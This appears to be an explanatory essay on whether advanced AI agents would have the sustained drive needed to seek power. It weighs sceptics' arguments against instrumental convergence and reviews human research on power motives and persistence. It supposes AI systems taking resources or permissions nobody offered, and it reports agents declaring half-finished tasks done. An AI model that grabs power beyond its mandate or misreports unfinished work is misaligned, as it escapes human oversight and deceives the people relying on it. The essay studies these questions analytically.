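# Whether advanced AI agents would have the sustained drive that gaining power takes

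## The argument that AI would lack the drive to gain power

A central dispute about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is whether advanced systems would try to gain power. Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even against resistance, through resources, position or control over others. Worried researchers argue that a system much more capable than people could take power from them. Sceptics reply that gaining power also takes drive, which is whatever keeps an agent working toward an aim over time. Drive need not be a feeling, although in people it often comes with one. People who reach great power usually work at it for years and recover from defeats on the way, and a machine might lack the drive to do that.

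Much of the sceptical case starts from the observation that the most intelligent people seldom rule. One explanation is that they lack the interest or the stamina. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that the smartest humans do not want to dominate the others. He said brilliant problem-solvers "have no desire to be anyone's boss", and counted himself among them. His interviewer replied that the people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. They could both be right, in which case intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate things, and reaching the top takes the urge.

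Sweden has unusually good data on the traits of people who reach top jobs, because its military used to test almost every man at about 18, before he had a career. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, the economists Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the test results of 1.3 million men with company records and found 26,000 who ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large firm (one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor, about $1.3 billion) ranked in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and fewer than one in five of these executives came from the top 5%. Military psychologists had also interviewed every conscript and scored him on traits such as persistence, initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This score predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive tests did. Even together, the traits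 left most of the outcome unexplained. The men in managerial jobs who had a better combination of traits than the median large-firm chief executive, but did not get such a post in those seven years, outnumbered large-firm chief executives by more than 100 to one.

The observation holds only in a weaker form in politics. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests and found that Swedish politicians are on average significantly smarter than the people they represent. The gap widens at each step from unelected candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. People in high office are therefore well above average, though most of the ablest people do not hold it. That is partly because there are few positions. The Swedish parliament has 349 seats, so most clever Swedes would be outside it whatever they wanted.

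It is harder to tell why the others stay out, because the test scores do not measure who wanted the job. In Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, Knüpfer suggested that many of the smartest may not be interested because they think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that for most people, starting a billion-dollar company returns too little for the effort, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On his account, people do want what power brings, but the effort puts them off. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) agrees that "The physicists are not running the world" but attributes little of this to drive. He argues that power comes mostly from having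 the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and that a brilliant schemer without those gets nowhere.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If able people don't seek power because they don't care about it, an AI that doesn't care about it presumably wouldn't seek it either. If they don't seek it because it takes too much work, an AI that could do the work with little effort would have less reason to abstain. And if authority and trust are what is scarce, a lack of drive may not be the main obstacle for either people or AI.

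### The four premises

Sceptics usually make this argument in pieces, and the pieces are easier to test when written down together. The full argument follows, with what would refute each premise beside it.

1. Gaining great power takes effort that lasts for years and survives setbacks. Cases in which great power came quickly, or with little effort, would refute this.
2. In people, a felt want sustains that effort. People who rose to great power over decades without any strong feeling about what they were working for would refute it.
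3. AI systems lack this want. A felt want in an AI system would refute it, if anyone found a way to detect one.
4. Nothing else would sustain the effort in AI systems. Anything that kept an AI system at a long pursuit without a felt want would refute it.

Therefore an AI system would not accumulate power, however intelligent it was.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The premise about human feeling matters because, if people could pursue power for decades without feeling any desire, nobody would think that lacking desire disqualified an AI. The premise that sceptics most easily leave unstated is that nothing else would take the place of feeling. Even if a writer shows that AI systems feel no ambition, the conclusion does not follow until the writer also rules out substitutes.

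Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) carefully defends the claim that AI systems lack the drive to gain power. Heylighen argues that an organism must keep taking in resources and repairing itself or it dies, and that this need gives it an internal drive to seek some conditions and avoid others. A computer program has no such need. If the electricity failed, he writes, the AI would simply stop without trying to restore it, because the data centre's staff and hardware look after the supply and the supply plays no part in the AI's decisions. He calls AI systems "allotelic", meaning that the goals they form are at best subordinate to a goal that a user supplies. He also argues that developers and users select AI for usefulness, which favours submissiveness, even flattery, over dominance.

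Heylighen grants that language models pick up preferences from human writing, but he thinks these preferences lack the bodily basis that makes an animal's values persist when nobody is interacting with it. This is an argument for the premise that nothing else would sustain the effort.

Others reach similar conclusions with shorter arguments. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself, and that the wish to dominate comes from evolution. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes the strongest claim. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (July 2026), he writes that a superintelligent AI would do nothing except "sit there waiting for some input". This rules out feelings as a source of drive, along with anything else in the system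 that could start or sustain a pursuit.

Each step has drawn objections, and two of them show how much depends on the wording. A former chief executive of several companies wrote, in the LessWrong forum discussion *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, that he had never wanted to dominate anyone and had wanted to do a good job for his shareholders. He thinks that most people who seek money and power seek them for the sake of something else. If he is right, many powerful people are not sustained by felt ambition, the emotional wish to rise, win or rule. The premise about human feeling could still hold in a broader form, since wanting to do a good job is also a felt want. But broadening the premise in this way makes it less useful for showing that an AI would have to crave power before it pursued any.

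The other objection is that developers might build in the drive for power. Patel notes that whatever skills and drives a successful politician has could exist in a digital mind. LeCun answers in the TIME interview that building in a wish to dominate would be stupid and that nobody would buy the result. When the interviewer asked about a person who wants to dominate and programs that goal into an AI, LeCun said that smarter, well-behaved AI systems would take the bad one down. Here he concedes that an AI could have the goal and relies on other systems to stop it, which is a different defence from the one he began with.

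### Wanting power, keeping up the pursuit, and outside help

Writers on both sides often conflate three questions: whether an AI would want power, whether it could sustain the pursuit of power, and whether something outside it could sustain that pursuit on its behalf. Kaplan's picture of a machine waiting for input does not settle all three, though it may appear to, because a machine that acts whenever it gets input will keep acting for as long as somebody supplies input, whether or not the machine wants anything.

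An AI could work steadily through a long assignment, such as a month of bookkeeping, without any interest in power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* allows for this possibility by distinguishing between kinds of goal-directedness. Commercial pressure and training may well favour systems that pursue goals, but it is unclear whether they favour the kind of goal-directedness that amounts to a "zealous drive to control the universe".

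Conversely, a system might at some moment choose to take a resource or a permission that nobody had offered it, and then fail to follow through. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI systems that work on long tasks, describes systems that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from their original goal. A system with those habits would be bad at carrying out a long plan to gain power, whatever its aims.

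Wanting power can mean feeling ambition or, in a looser sense, making choices that tend toward gaining resources and control, which can happen without any feeling. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking in the looser sense, as the tendency to keep options open and acquire resources that help with whatever goal a system has. This applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as resources and survival. Arguing that AI would not feel ambition therefore does not show that it would lack this tendency.

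The simplest case of outside help is a person who wants power and uses AI to get it. The person supplies the desire, and perhaps the patience too, and the AI does the work. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that the AI itself seeks nothing, as Kaplan does when he says that if someone tasked an AI with wiping out humanity, the fault would be ours. But it matters a good deal to the four-premise argument whether "nothing else" covers only what is inside the AI or also outside help.

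### How a language model works and becomes an agent

The systems at issue in 2026 are mostly language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, a small piece at a time. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what a model produces. Developers set the weights during training and then, as Heylighen describes it, freeze them, so the model does not learn from its later conversations.

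Training begins with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict missing or following words in billions of human-written passages. The training procedure strengthens connections that produce predictions close to the real text and weakens those that don't, until the weights encode regularities of human language and knowledge. The passages include much of what people have written about ambition.

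Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people's judgements of the model's answers, or from success at economically valuable tasks such as coding. Patel has the latter kind of training in mind when he doubts that today's gains in intelligence translate into power.

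Each such training attempt, from start to score, is an episode. A programming episode might begin with a bug report and end when an automatic test shows whether the fix works. Chen and colleagues use the word similarly, for one complete attempt at a task that ends in success, failure or running out of time. They warn against confusing an episode with a session, the period in which a user and a system interact.

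When the model runs, it works from its weights and its context window, the text it can attend to at once. The window includes the user's request, any documents supplied and the model's own earlier output. Text that has fallen out of the window cannot affect what the model does next unless something puts it back in. Chen and colleagues point out that even a system with a very large window may start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

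In ordinary usage, an agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal and uses the results to choose its next action. A language model becomes an agent when its output can trigger actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, and it receives the results as new text. Chen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean the model, its prompts and the method that turns its output into actions. They treat the rest of the system separately.

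An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model that lets it act repeatedly. The scaffold includes the control loop that calls the model again after each action, the tools, the stored notes that serve as memory, and the rules for retrying after a failure. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. They list as an open problem how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

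A language model on its own fits Kaplan's description fairly well, since it produces an answer and then does nothing until more text arrives. In an agent, the control loop sends the next text, so the work continues without a person typing anything. Whether the AI is then sustaining its own pursuit, or something outside it is, depends on whether "the AI" means the model alone or the model with its scaffold.

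## The desire for power as a predictor of who gets it

The Swedish conscripts' test scores helped to predict who would run a company, but not who wanted to. Since the 1950s, some psychologists have tried to measure the desire for power and test whether people who have more of it rise further. Their results bear on the sceptics' first premise, that gaining great power takes years of effort that survives setbacks. If desire measured at the start of a career predicts rank many years later, one explanation is that it kept people working toward rank.

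### A wish that people misreport

The need for power is a lasting wish to have impact on other people or to control them. *Power Is the Great Motivator* (McClelland and Burnham, 1976) describes it as a concern for influencing people, and stresses that it need not lead to dictatorial behaviour. The paper distinguishes it from the need for achievement, which is the wish to do something better or more efficiently than before. A salesman who wants to beat last year's figures has a need for achievement. If he would rather have 40 other salespeople adopt his methods, he is closer to having a need for power.

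People also confuse the need for power with dominance motivation, the wish to prevail over others. A teacher who wants to shape how her pupils think has a need for power, but she may not want to beat anyone. High self-regard is also different, because it is an opinion about oneself. Someone can think he is the most capable person in the firm without wanting to run it.

Psychologists usually measure the need for power by asking people to write stories. *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* (Steinmann et al., 2016) used a typical version of this method. Participants saw six pictures for ten seconds each, including a ship's captain, a boxer and a couple by a river. After each picture, they were asked to spend about four minutes writing a story about what the people in it were thinking, what had happened before and what would happen next. Two trained scorers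 then counted the passages in which a character took strong action that influenced others, which indicated the need for power. Passages about excellent performance or successful competition counted toward the need for achievement, and those about warm relationships or sadness at being apart counted toward the need for affiliation.

Psychologists use this roundabout procedure because, in theory, a motive is a preference for a certain kind of pleasure that forms in childhood and that people do not hold in words. On a questionnaire, people can report only what they believe about themselves. McClelland and Burnham illustrate the difference with a sales manager they call Ken Briggs. His questionnaire answers showed that he knew his job called for influencing others more than achieving things himself. But his stories put him above the 90th percentile for need for achievement and at about the 15th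 for need for power. Briggs suspected that the instruments were inaccurate until he learned that his subordinates' ratings put his office between the 10th and 15th percentiles nationally on several measures. He then admitted that he had been miserable as a manager for years, and he eventually went back to selling.

McClelland and Burnham chose that case to make their point, so it is weak evidence that stories are more accurate in general. But the two methods seem to measure different things. Kostanić (2025), in *Kad je više manje*, a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb on motives and leadership, cites psychologists who argue that stories and questionnaires reflect separate motivational systems, which are linked to different behaviour. If they are right, a questionnaire study that finds no effect of the power motive does not refute a story-based study that finds one.

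Scoring the stories depends on judgement, though trained scorers can agree closely. In the study by Steinmann and colleagues, two scorers read the same quarter of the stories, and their counts of power passages correlated at 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows that they applied the rules in the same way, but the rules could still measure something other than a wish for power. The counts also rose with the length of the stories (a correlation of 0.69), and the researchers had to correct for this. The average leader wrote 387 words containing fewer than four power passages, so one passage more or less could noticeably change a person's rank.

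### Promotion over 16 years

McClelland did not think a need for power was enough to make a successful manager. He proposed the leadership motive pattern, which combines a moderate to high need for power, a low need for affiliation and high activity inhibition. Activity inhibition is a tendency to restrain one's impulses, which researchers measure by counting how often a person uses the word "not" in the stories. McClelland reasoned that a manager who needs to be liked will make exceptions to the rules, which other employees find unfair, and that a manager without restraint will use power impulsively. McClelland and Burnham report from earlier research that people with a strong need for power and little restraint were more often rude, drank too much and collected prestige symbols such as fancy cars. Those with a strong need for power and high restraint tended to get elected to more offices.

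The most important test of whether the leadership motive pattern predicts promotion is a 1982 study by McClelland and Richard Boyatzis. They followed more than 200 managers at the American telephone company AT&T, and compared the motives in stories the managers had written early on with the level each had reached eight and 16 years later. At both points, managers with the pattern had risen significantly higher than those without it. Because the stories came first, the later promotions could not have produced the motives. Most other studies in this field measured motive and success at the same time, so they cannot rule out that success produced the motive.

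The prediction failed for managers with engineering responsibilities. Steinmann and colleagues explain that promotion in lower and technical posts depends more on a person's own professional work than on the ability to lead. They also criticise most studies of the pattern for using cut-off scores to separate people with it from people without it, which makes it hard to know how much each motive contributed. The managers with the pattern might have risen because they wanted influence, because they restrained themselves, or because they did not mind being disliked.

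Promotion in such a study also falls well short of great power. *Study Bray & Howard (1983)*, in the World Database of Happiness, covers male managers at the same company from 1956 to 1980. The company had seven levels of management, with the president at the top. Of the 266 men whose final level is listed, three had become vice-presidents and none had become president. More than 80% were at the third level or below, and the third was the normal level for a graduate. A motive that helps explain why one man reached the fourth level and another stayed at the second may do little to explain who comes to run a country.

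In a 1976 article, McClelland and Burnham examined how well managers did their jobs rather than how high they rose. They surveyed more than 50 managers at one large company and counted those whose subordinates had higher morale as better managers. They justified this measure by comparing the company's 16 sales districts, where higher morale in April 1973 went with larger sales gains that year. The better managers tended to have a stronger need for power, but they differed most from the poorer ones in whether that need exceeded their need to be liked. It did for 80% of the better sales managers and 10% of the poorer ones. In research, product development and operations, the shares were 73% and 22%.

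The survey provides little evidence about who becomes a manager, except that more than 70% of the managers scored above the average person on need for power. Either people who want influence are more likely to become managers, or managing makes people want influence, and a single survey cannot show which.

Cornelius and Lane (1984), in *The power motive and managerial success*, got different results for performance and position. They studied all 21 centre managers and 18 curriculum directors at a company that taught second languages to full-time students at 23 centres. The leadership motive pattern was unrelated to managers' administrative performance or their subordinates' morale. Among first-line supervisors, the need for affiliation was associated with good performance and favourable staff attitudes. Cornelius and Lane concluded that wanting to influence others may not be critical for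 success in technical and professional settings.

However, they also found that managers with the pattern tended to work at the more important centres, even though these managers were no better at the work. This result supports McClelland if the question is who gets power rather than who manages well. The support is weak, because with only 39 managers a few appointments could have produced the result, and working at a prestigious centre might itself strengthen a person's wish for influence.

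### Presidents

Psychologists can measure people's motives by scoring stories they write about pictures. Since past presidents could not take this test, the American psychologist David Winter applied the same kind of scoring to their inaugural addresses. In a 1987 study, he compared the motives in these speeches with those in popular writing of the same period. Presidents whose motives resembled the public's did better in elections, but historians' ratings of greatness were related to the president's own motives, including the need for power. On this evidence, winning the presidency depends partly on how well a candidate's motives match the public's, though a strong desire for power may make a president more memorable.

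Robert House, William Spangler and James Woycke (1991) used motive scores of this kind to study charisma and performance in the presidency. According to Steinmann and colleagues, this study and a related paper by Spangler and House linked the need for power to charisma and performance in office, though results varied across measures. The need for achievement was negatively associated with outcomes such as perceived greatness, possibly because presidents who care most about doing things well themselves find it hard to delegate.

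Presidents are the only people in this literature who held great power, but the studies of them are the weakest evidence of how people get it. They cover only people who reached the office, with no comparison group of ambitious politicians who never did. Advisers also help write inaugural addresses, so the scores may partly reflect a speechwriter's motives or beliefs about what the public wanted to hear.

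### When wanting power doesn't help

Later research qualifies McClelland's account, especially the idea that successful leaders care little about being close to others. A 2015 study of 70 managers by Steinmann and colleagues found that a need for affiliation helped managers' careers if they also had a restrained need for power. The researchers attribute the difference from McClelland's findings to changes in work, which has become less hierarchical and relies more on teams and networks.

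In a 2016 study, Steinmann and colleagues paired 70 leaders with one follower each. The leaders' need for power had no significant association with any outcome on its own. Among leaders with a high need for achievement, those who wanted power more had more satisfied followers and reported better income growth if they also had a high need for affiliation. If their need for affiliation was low, a stronger need for power went with worse results. The combination of the three needs accounted for a further 10.2% of the variation in followers' job satisfaction and 9.7% of the variation in their satisfaction with the leader, but it had no significant effect on followers' performance.

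These results are tentative. The researchers estimated 11 effects from 70 pairs, so chance could easily explain some of them. They asked each leader to pass the survey to the follower he or she worked with most closely, who may have been unusually well disposed toward the leader. They also measured career success with a single question about how the leader's income had changed over the previous 12 months, which is a poor measure of power. In a ten-year study that Steinmann and colleagues cite, McClelland and Carol Franz found that the need for achievement predicted income, while accomplishment at work depended on a restrained need for power.

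Kostanić used a larger sample, 201 managers and 661 subordinates, to test whether a motive can be too strong. She found an inverted U for the need for affiliation, with moderate managers rated best for effectiveness and the quality of their decisions. The need for power also had a curved relation with subordinates' job satisfaction and their ratings of the manager's effectiveness. Earlier studies that assumed a straight-line relation could therefore have missed a real one or misjudged its size. Her outcomes are again subordinates' opinions, so they are better evidence of who pleases staff than of who gets promoted.

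Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) tested whether nasty people get ahead. Their paper, *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, describes two studies that measured people's personalities before they began their careers and their power at work about 14 years later. Extraverts had gained more power than others, but disagreeable people had not. Anderson and colleagues found that this was because disagreeable people behaved more aggressively, which helped them, but also less generously, which hurt them about as much.

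This counts against the idea that power goes to people who trample on others, but not the idea that it goes to people who want it, since a generous, sociable person may want influence badly. It also suggests that dominance motivation is a poor proxy for the need for power when predicting who rises. A person needs the cooperation of others to rise in an organisation, and a visible wish to beat them can make that cooperation harder to win.

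### Intelligence and other traits

McClelland argued for much of his career that intelligence tests predict success poorly and that psychologists should test for something else. *Identifying competencies with behavioral event interviews* (McClelland, 1998) cites research on students at an excellent liberal arts college. Their scores on the Scholastic Assessment Test, used in American college admissions, had no relation, or a negative one, to later success in law, medicine, business and teaching. Skills the students had acquired at college did predict it. Critics replied that intelligence tests worked well and that nobody had shown the alternative to be better. McClelland also pointed to dozens of studies that linked interview-based measures to success among senior executives. Consulting firms, including McBer & Company, which Burnham had run, carried out these studies, and many remained unpublished,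 so outsiders could not check them.

The weakness of the college result is that an excellent college admits students partly on their test scores, so its students differ little in what the test measures, and small differences can't predict much. The Swedish enlistment data avoid this problem because they include men who would never have got into such a college. Intelligence does predict success in these data, though for chief executives the interview score predicts it better. Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians also scored above the population average for leadership in the interview.

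The Swedish studies support McClelland's general claim that much of what takes people to the top is not intelligence. They don't support his more specific claim about the need for power, because the military psychologists didn't measure it. The traits they did measure could help people rise whether or not they wanted to control anybody.

### How much of the first premise is left

Some parts of the premise have better evidence than others. There is good evidence that promotion takes a long time. At AT&T, men took years to climb a few levels, and most never got far. But organisations usually promote people step by step, so some of that time is just spent waiting for a post to open up.

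The evidence that gaining power takes sustained effort is weaker. None of the researchers measured how hard people worked or for how long, so the role of effort is an inference from the link between motive and rank. The best support is McClelland and Burnham's report that managers with a restrained need for power said they liked to work and seemed to enjoy its discipline, while people with a high need for achievement preferred to get the same result in less time or with less effort. This fits the idea that the wish for influence sustains long careers, but it rests on what managers said about themselves, and McClelland distrusted self-reports as evidence of motives.

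These studies don't show whether gaining power requires persisting through setbacks, because the researchers recorded where people ended up and not what went wrong along the way. Research on persistence and on recovery from defeat addresses this question more directly.

The word "great" is the hardest to justify, because nearly all the subjects were already managers, and the studies compare those who had some authority with those who had somewhat more. The studies also treat rank as power. An adviser with no staff can sometimes get more of what he wants than the executive he advises, but a study that records job titles would count him as a failure.

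The premise that gaining power takes sustained drive is not literally true, because some people get great power with little effort. Hereditary monarchs are born to it, and heirs to large companies may be too. A weaker version is true. People who start with no special advantage usually need years to gain great power, and in some organisations those who want influence and can restrain themselves climb faster. This version is enough for the sceptics only if an AI system would also have to start from the bottom. A system that people put in charge of something important on its first day would be more like an heir.

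## Persistence after setbacks in human careers

Persistence means continuing to pursue an aim after failing at it. It is separate from the need for power. A woman who longs to be a minister may give up after losing one election, and a man with no interest in influencing anyone may spend 30 years trying to grow the heaviest pumpkin in the county.

Winston Churchill lost ministerial office when his party lost the British election of 1929. He then fell out with its leaders over self-government for India, and for ten years no prime minister gave him a post. His persistence in parliament, where he warned against German rearmament, kept him available for office, but it took Britain's declaration of war in September 1939 to bring him back into government. Eight months later he became prime minister, at 65. Voters turned his party out in 1945, and he led the opposition for six years before becoming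 prime minister again.

### How well persistence predicts success

Psychologists' best-known measure of persistence is grit, a questionnaire score for perseverance and commitment to long-term goals. Its most famous result comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point, where cadets with above-average grit were supposedly 99% more likely than average cadets to finish basic training. The psychologist Marcus Credé re-examined the claim and put the increase at about 3%, according to his employer, Iowa State University (2016). The 99% figure came from reading an increase in odds as an increase in probability. If 95 of every 100 average cadets finish, the odds of finishing are 19 to 1, and doubling those odds raises the number who finish only to 97 or 98.

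*Much ado about grit* (2017), a meta-analysis by Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms, pooled the results of earlier studies, covering 88 samples and 66,807 people. Grit overlapped very strongly with conscientiousness, a trait that psychologists had measured for decades. Its correlation with performance was about 0.18, so differences in grit account for roughly 3% of the differences in performance. Questions about sustained effort predicted performance better than questions about keeping the same interests, and they helped to predict academic results even after allowing for conscientiousness. Persistence therefore helps somewhat, but much of this evidence comes from schools and training courses, where the way to succeed is laid out and everyone gets about the same number of attempts. Grit might matter more in careers where people can try as often as they like.

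Researchers can see which election candidates run again after losing. Wasserman (2018), in *Gender Differences in Politician Persistence*, followed more than 11,000 candidates for local office in California and compared narrow losers with narrow winners, who should be alike in most other ways because chance largely decides such close races. Losing made men 16 percentage points less likely to run again within four years, and women 25 points less likely. In the 2023 version of the paper, Wasserman found a smaller difference between men and women among candidates with previous elective experience, and Wasserman (2021), in *Up the Political Ladder*, found none among candidates for state legislatures.

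State candidates who lose are less likely than winners to run again, by 38 percentage points for men and 39 for women, according to UC Davis' *Win or Lose, Women Are Seeking Election for the Long Haul*. Defeat deterred first-time candidates more than experienced ones. Discouragement is probably only part of the reason, because winners usually want to keep their office, while losers must raise money again to challenge an opponent who now has the advantages of incumbency. The figures also don't measure whether the losers who ran again did any better.

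Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, tested whether second attempts go better among 8,753 founders of companies backed by venture capital (money from investors who buy stakes in young firms). They counted a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so. After adjusting for factors such as industry, year and location, they estimated a 30% chance of success for founders who had already succeeded. The chance was 22% for founders whose previous company had failed and 21% for first-time founders, so failure seems to have taught founders very little.

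The comparison probably overstates how well founders do after a failure, since the data include only those who persuaded venture capitalists to back them again. Timing also mattered a great deal. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues think that choosing when to start a company is partly a skill, because founders who chose well once tended to do so again. They also suggest that a past success makes the next one more likely by attracting better staff and customers, an advantage that founders returning from a failure lack.

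### What persistence is worth when the odds stay the same

The founders' results suggest a simple model, in which failing neither helps nor hurts the next attempt. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure the person quits with probability q. Eventual success, S, can come about in two ways. The person succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails, carries on, and is then back where she started. The probability of failing and carrying on is (1 − p)(1 − q), so

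S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + q − pq)

The average number of attempts is 1 / (p + q − pq).

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance of quitting after a failure (q) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 50% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 50% | 75% | 1.3 |

Someone with a 10% chance of success per attempt and a 50% chance of quitting after each failure has about an 18% chance of eventually succeeding. Cutting the chance of quitting to 10% raises that to about 53%, while doubling the chance of success per attempt raises it only to 33%. For most people, any one attempt at high office is unlikely to succeed, so this is the best argument for the sceptics' premise that gaining great power takes continued effort after setbacks.

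The last row, by contrast, shows that persistence matters less when each attempt is likely to succeed. Someone with a 60% chance per attempt has a 75% chance of eventually succeeding, even if she has a 50% chance of quitting after each failure. An AI agent that was very good at each attempt would therefore have less need to keep trying.

The formula assumes independent attempts, constant p and q, and no time limit. Time limits hurt persistent people most. With a limit of five attempts, the chance of eventual success in the second row falls from 53% to 34%, while the first row stays at 18% because people who quit that readily rarely reach a sixth attempt. At four years per election campaign, 5.3 attempts would take 21 years.

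The other assumptions can fail in either direction. A defeat may lower p the next time by using up a candidate's money and reputation, or raise it by teaching her something. The chance of quitting also changes, as the first-time candidates show. People differ in p from the start, so a long run of failures is a sign that someone's odds were poor all along.

### Why some repeated attempts improve

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, examined whether people get better between failures. They used three large sets of records:

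- 776,721 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, where success meant winning the grant
- 58,111 start-ups backed by venture capital, where success meant going public or selling for a high price
- 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations, where success meant killing at least one person

In all three, people and groups did better on the last failure before a success than on their first attempt, though the evidence was weakest for start-ups. This improvement is hard to explain by luck alone. But runs of failure were also longer than a fixed chance of success would produce, and steady learning by everyone should have made them shorter.

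To explain this, Yin and colleagues treat an attempt as made up of parts, such as the budget, preliminary data and data management plan in a grant application. For each part, the applicant either writes a new version, which may turn out better or worse, or reuses the best version from her last k attempts. The better that version is, the less likely she is to replace it. If it scores x on a scale from 0 to 1, she writes a new one with probability (1 − x)^α, so a lower α makes her more likely to rewrite.

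The outcome depends on k, the number of past attempts the applicant draws on. With α = 0.6, the value in their simulations, she rewrites a section that scores 0.9 about one time in four. If she draws only on her latest attempt, a single poor rewrite loses the good section permanently. If she draws on the last two, she has to rewrite it twice in a row to lose it, which happens about one time in 16. When k is below 1/α (here about 1.7), as it is when she draws on only one attempt, quality soon stops rising, which Yin and colleagues call stagnation. Above that threshold, each attempt tends to be better and quicker to prepare than the one before. Drawing on three attempts gives the same long-run rate of improvement as drawing on all of them.

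The records fit this account. People who eventually succeeded took less and less time between one failure and the next, while those who never succeeded did not speed up. Both groups performed equally well on their first attempts, but only the eventual successes had improved by their second. For grant applicants, that improvement could have been chance. The timing of an applicant's first three failures predicted the outcome moderately well. Given one applicant who would succeed and one who would not, the prediction would rank them correctly about 70% of the time. However, the records contain dates and scores but no drafts, so Yin and colleagues inferred that people reused good parts and did not observe it.

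They also found that people who eventually succeeded had not failed more often than people who gave up. This is compatible with persistence being useful. Under the formula above, if everybody has the same p and q, the people who succeed after at least one failure and the people who quit will have failed equally often on average, yet a lower q for everyone would still mean more successes. The finding does count against the idea that the people who succeeded in these fields were more persistent. If they had been, and had been no better at each attempt, they should have failed more times before succeeding.

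Persistence is therefore worth most to people who keep what worked. Under the model, people who stagnate rewrite more than they need to, so their problem isn't laziness. This may also be why founders seemed to learn so little from failure on average, since the average would hide any split between those who improved and those who didn't.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that didn't. Drawing lessons from Churchill's career risks this error, because backbenchers who waited ten years for office and never got it are rarely the subject of popular biographies. The philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) make the same point about novelists in *Grit*. Most successful novelists were rejected many times first, but far more people were rejected many times and never found recognition.

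The formula shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of success per attempt and quit after half of their failures. On the first attempt, 100 succeed and 900 fail. Of those 900, 450 try again, and about 82 of them eventually succeed. The other 368 also tried again but never succeeded. Anyone who interviewed only the winners would conclude that carrying on after failure always works, when it worked for about 18% of the people who tried it.

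A study of persistence has to start with everyone who tried. Wasserman did this for elections, and Yin and colleagues did it for grants, using records of every application. The data on founders are less suitable because they leave out anyone who could not raise money again.

### When it is rational to carry on

Morton and Paul argue that people often quit because they have lost confidence that more effort will bring success, rather than because their willpower has failed. A graduate student whose papers keep getting rejected may still want an academic career and may not mind the work. She leaves because the rejections look like evidence that she won't succeed. If so, persistence depends partly on how a person weighs evidence, and that part need not come from strong feeling.

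Setbacks are often real evidence that a person's chances are lower than they first seemed. Suppose that half of all aspiring novelists have a 20% chance of success with each book, the other half have a 2% chance, and no writer knows which group she is in. Her chance with her first book is 11%. After five rejected books, the odds are nearly three to one that she is in the weaker group, and her chance with the sixth is about 7%. Whether she should write it depends on how much she wants to succeed and what else she could do with the time.

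Morton and Paul think that most difficult long-term projects would be out of reach for people who switched as soon as another option looked better, as a simple view of rational choice recommends, because nearly all such projects go through periods when the prospects look poor. A writer trying to get a novel published could instead refuse to reconsider, but then she could never notice that it was time to stop. She could also believe that success is up to her as long as she keeps trying, but that is seldom true of getting a novel published.

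Their own proposal concerns the evidential threshold, which is how strong new evidence must be before a person changes her belief. They argue that evidence about an uncertain future usually leaves room for reasonable people to set this threshold differently, and that committing to a goal is a good reason to set it higher. A student who hasn't chosen a subject can drop English after one disastrous grade, but once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should not be enough to make her quit. She should still change how she studies, and if bad results keep coming, she should eventually lower her expectations sharply. On this account, a person is stubborn if she carries on after the evidence has become strong enough to convince any reasonable person. A new commitment also doesn't justify discounting evidence she already had. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten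 minutes can't reasonably expect a world-class running career just because she resolves to have one.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises a difficulty for this account, which has to reconcile how a person reasons before she commits with how she reasons afterwards. On this account, the same bad exam counts for more the day before she chooses physics than the day after, although it is equally informative on both days. Morton and Paul can reply that only her situation has changed, since she now has a project that a passing loss of confidence could wreck. That explains why a higher threshold is useful to her, but someone who thinks only evidence should govern belief will not accept usefulness as a reason.

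They also think that the right threshold depends on how much failure would hurt the person. A student from a poor family who refuses to drop a class and then fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student would lose a few months. It may be wiser for the poorer student to watch for early signs of failure and quit sooner. Someone who gives up sooner than another person may therefore want the goal just as much but have less money to fall back on.

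## Feeling ambition and pursuing a goal persistently

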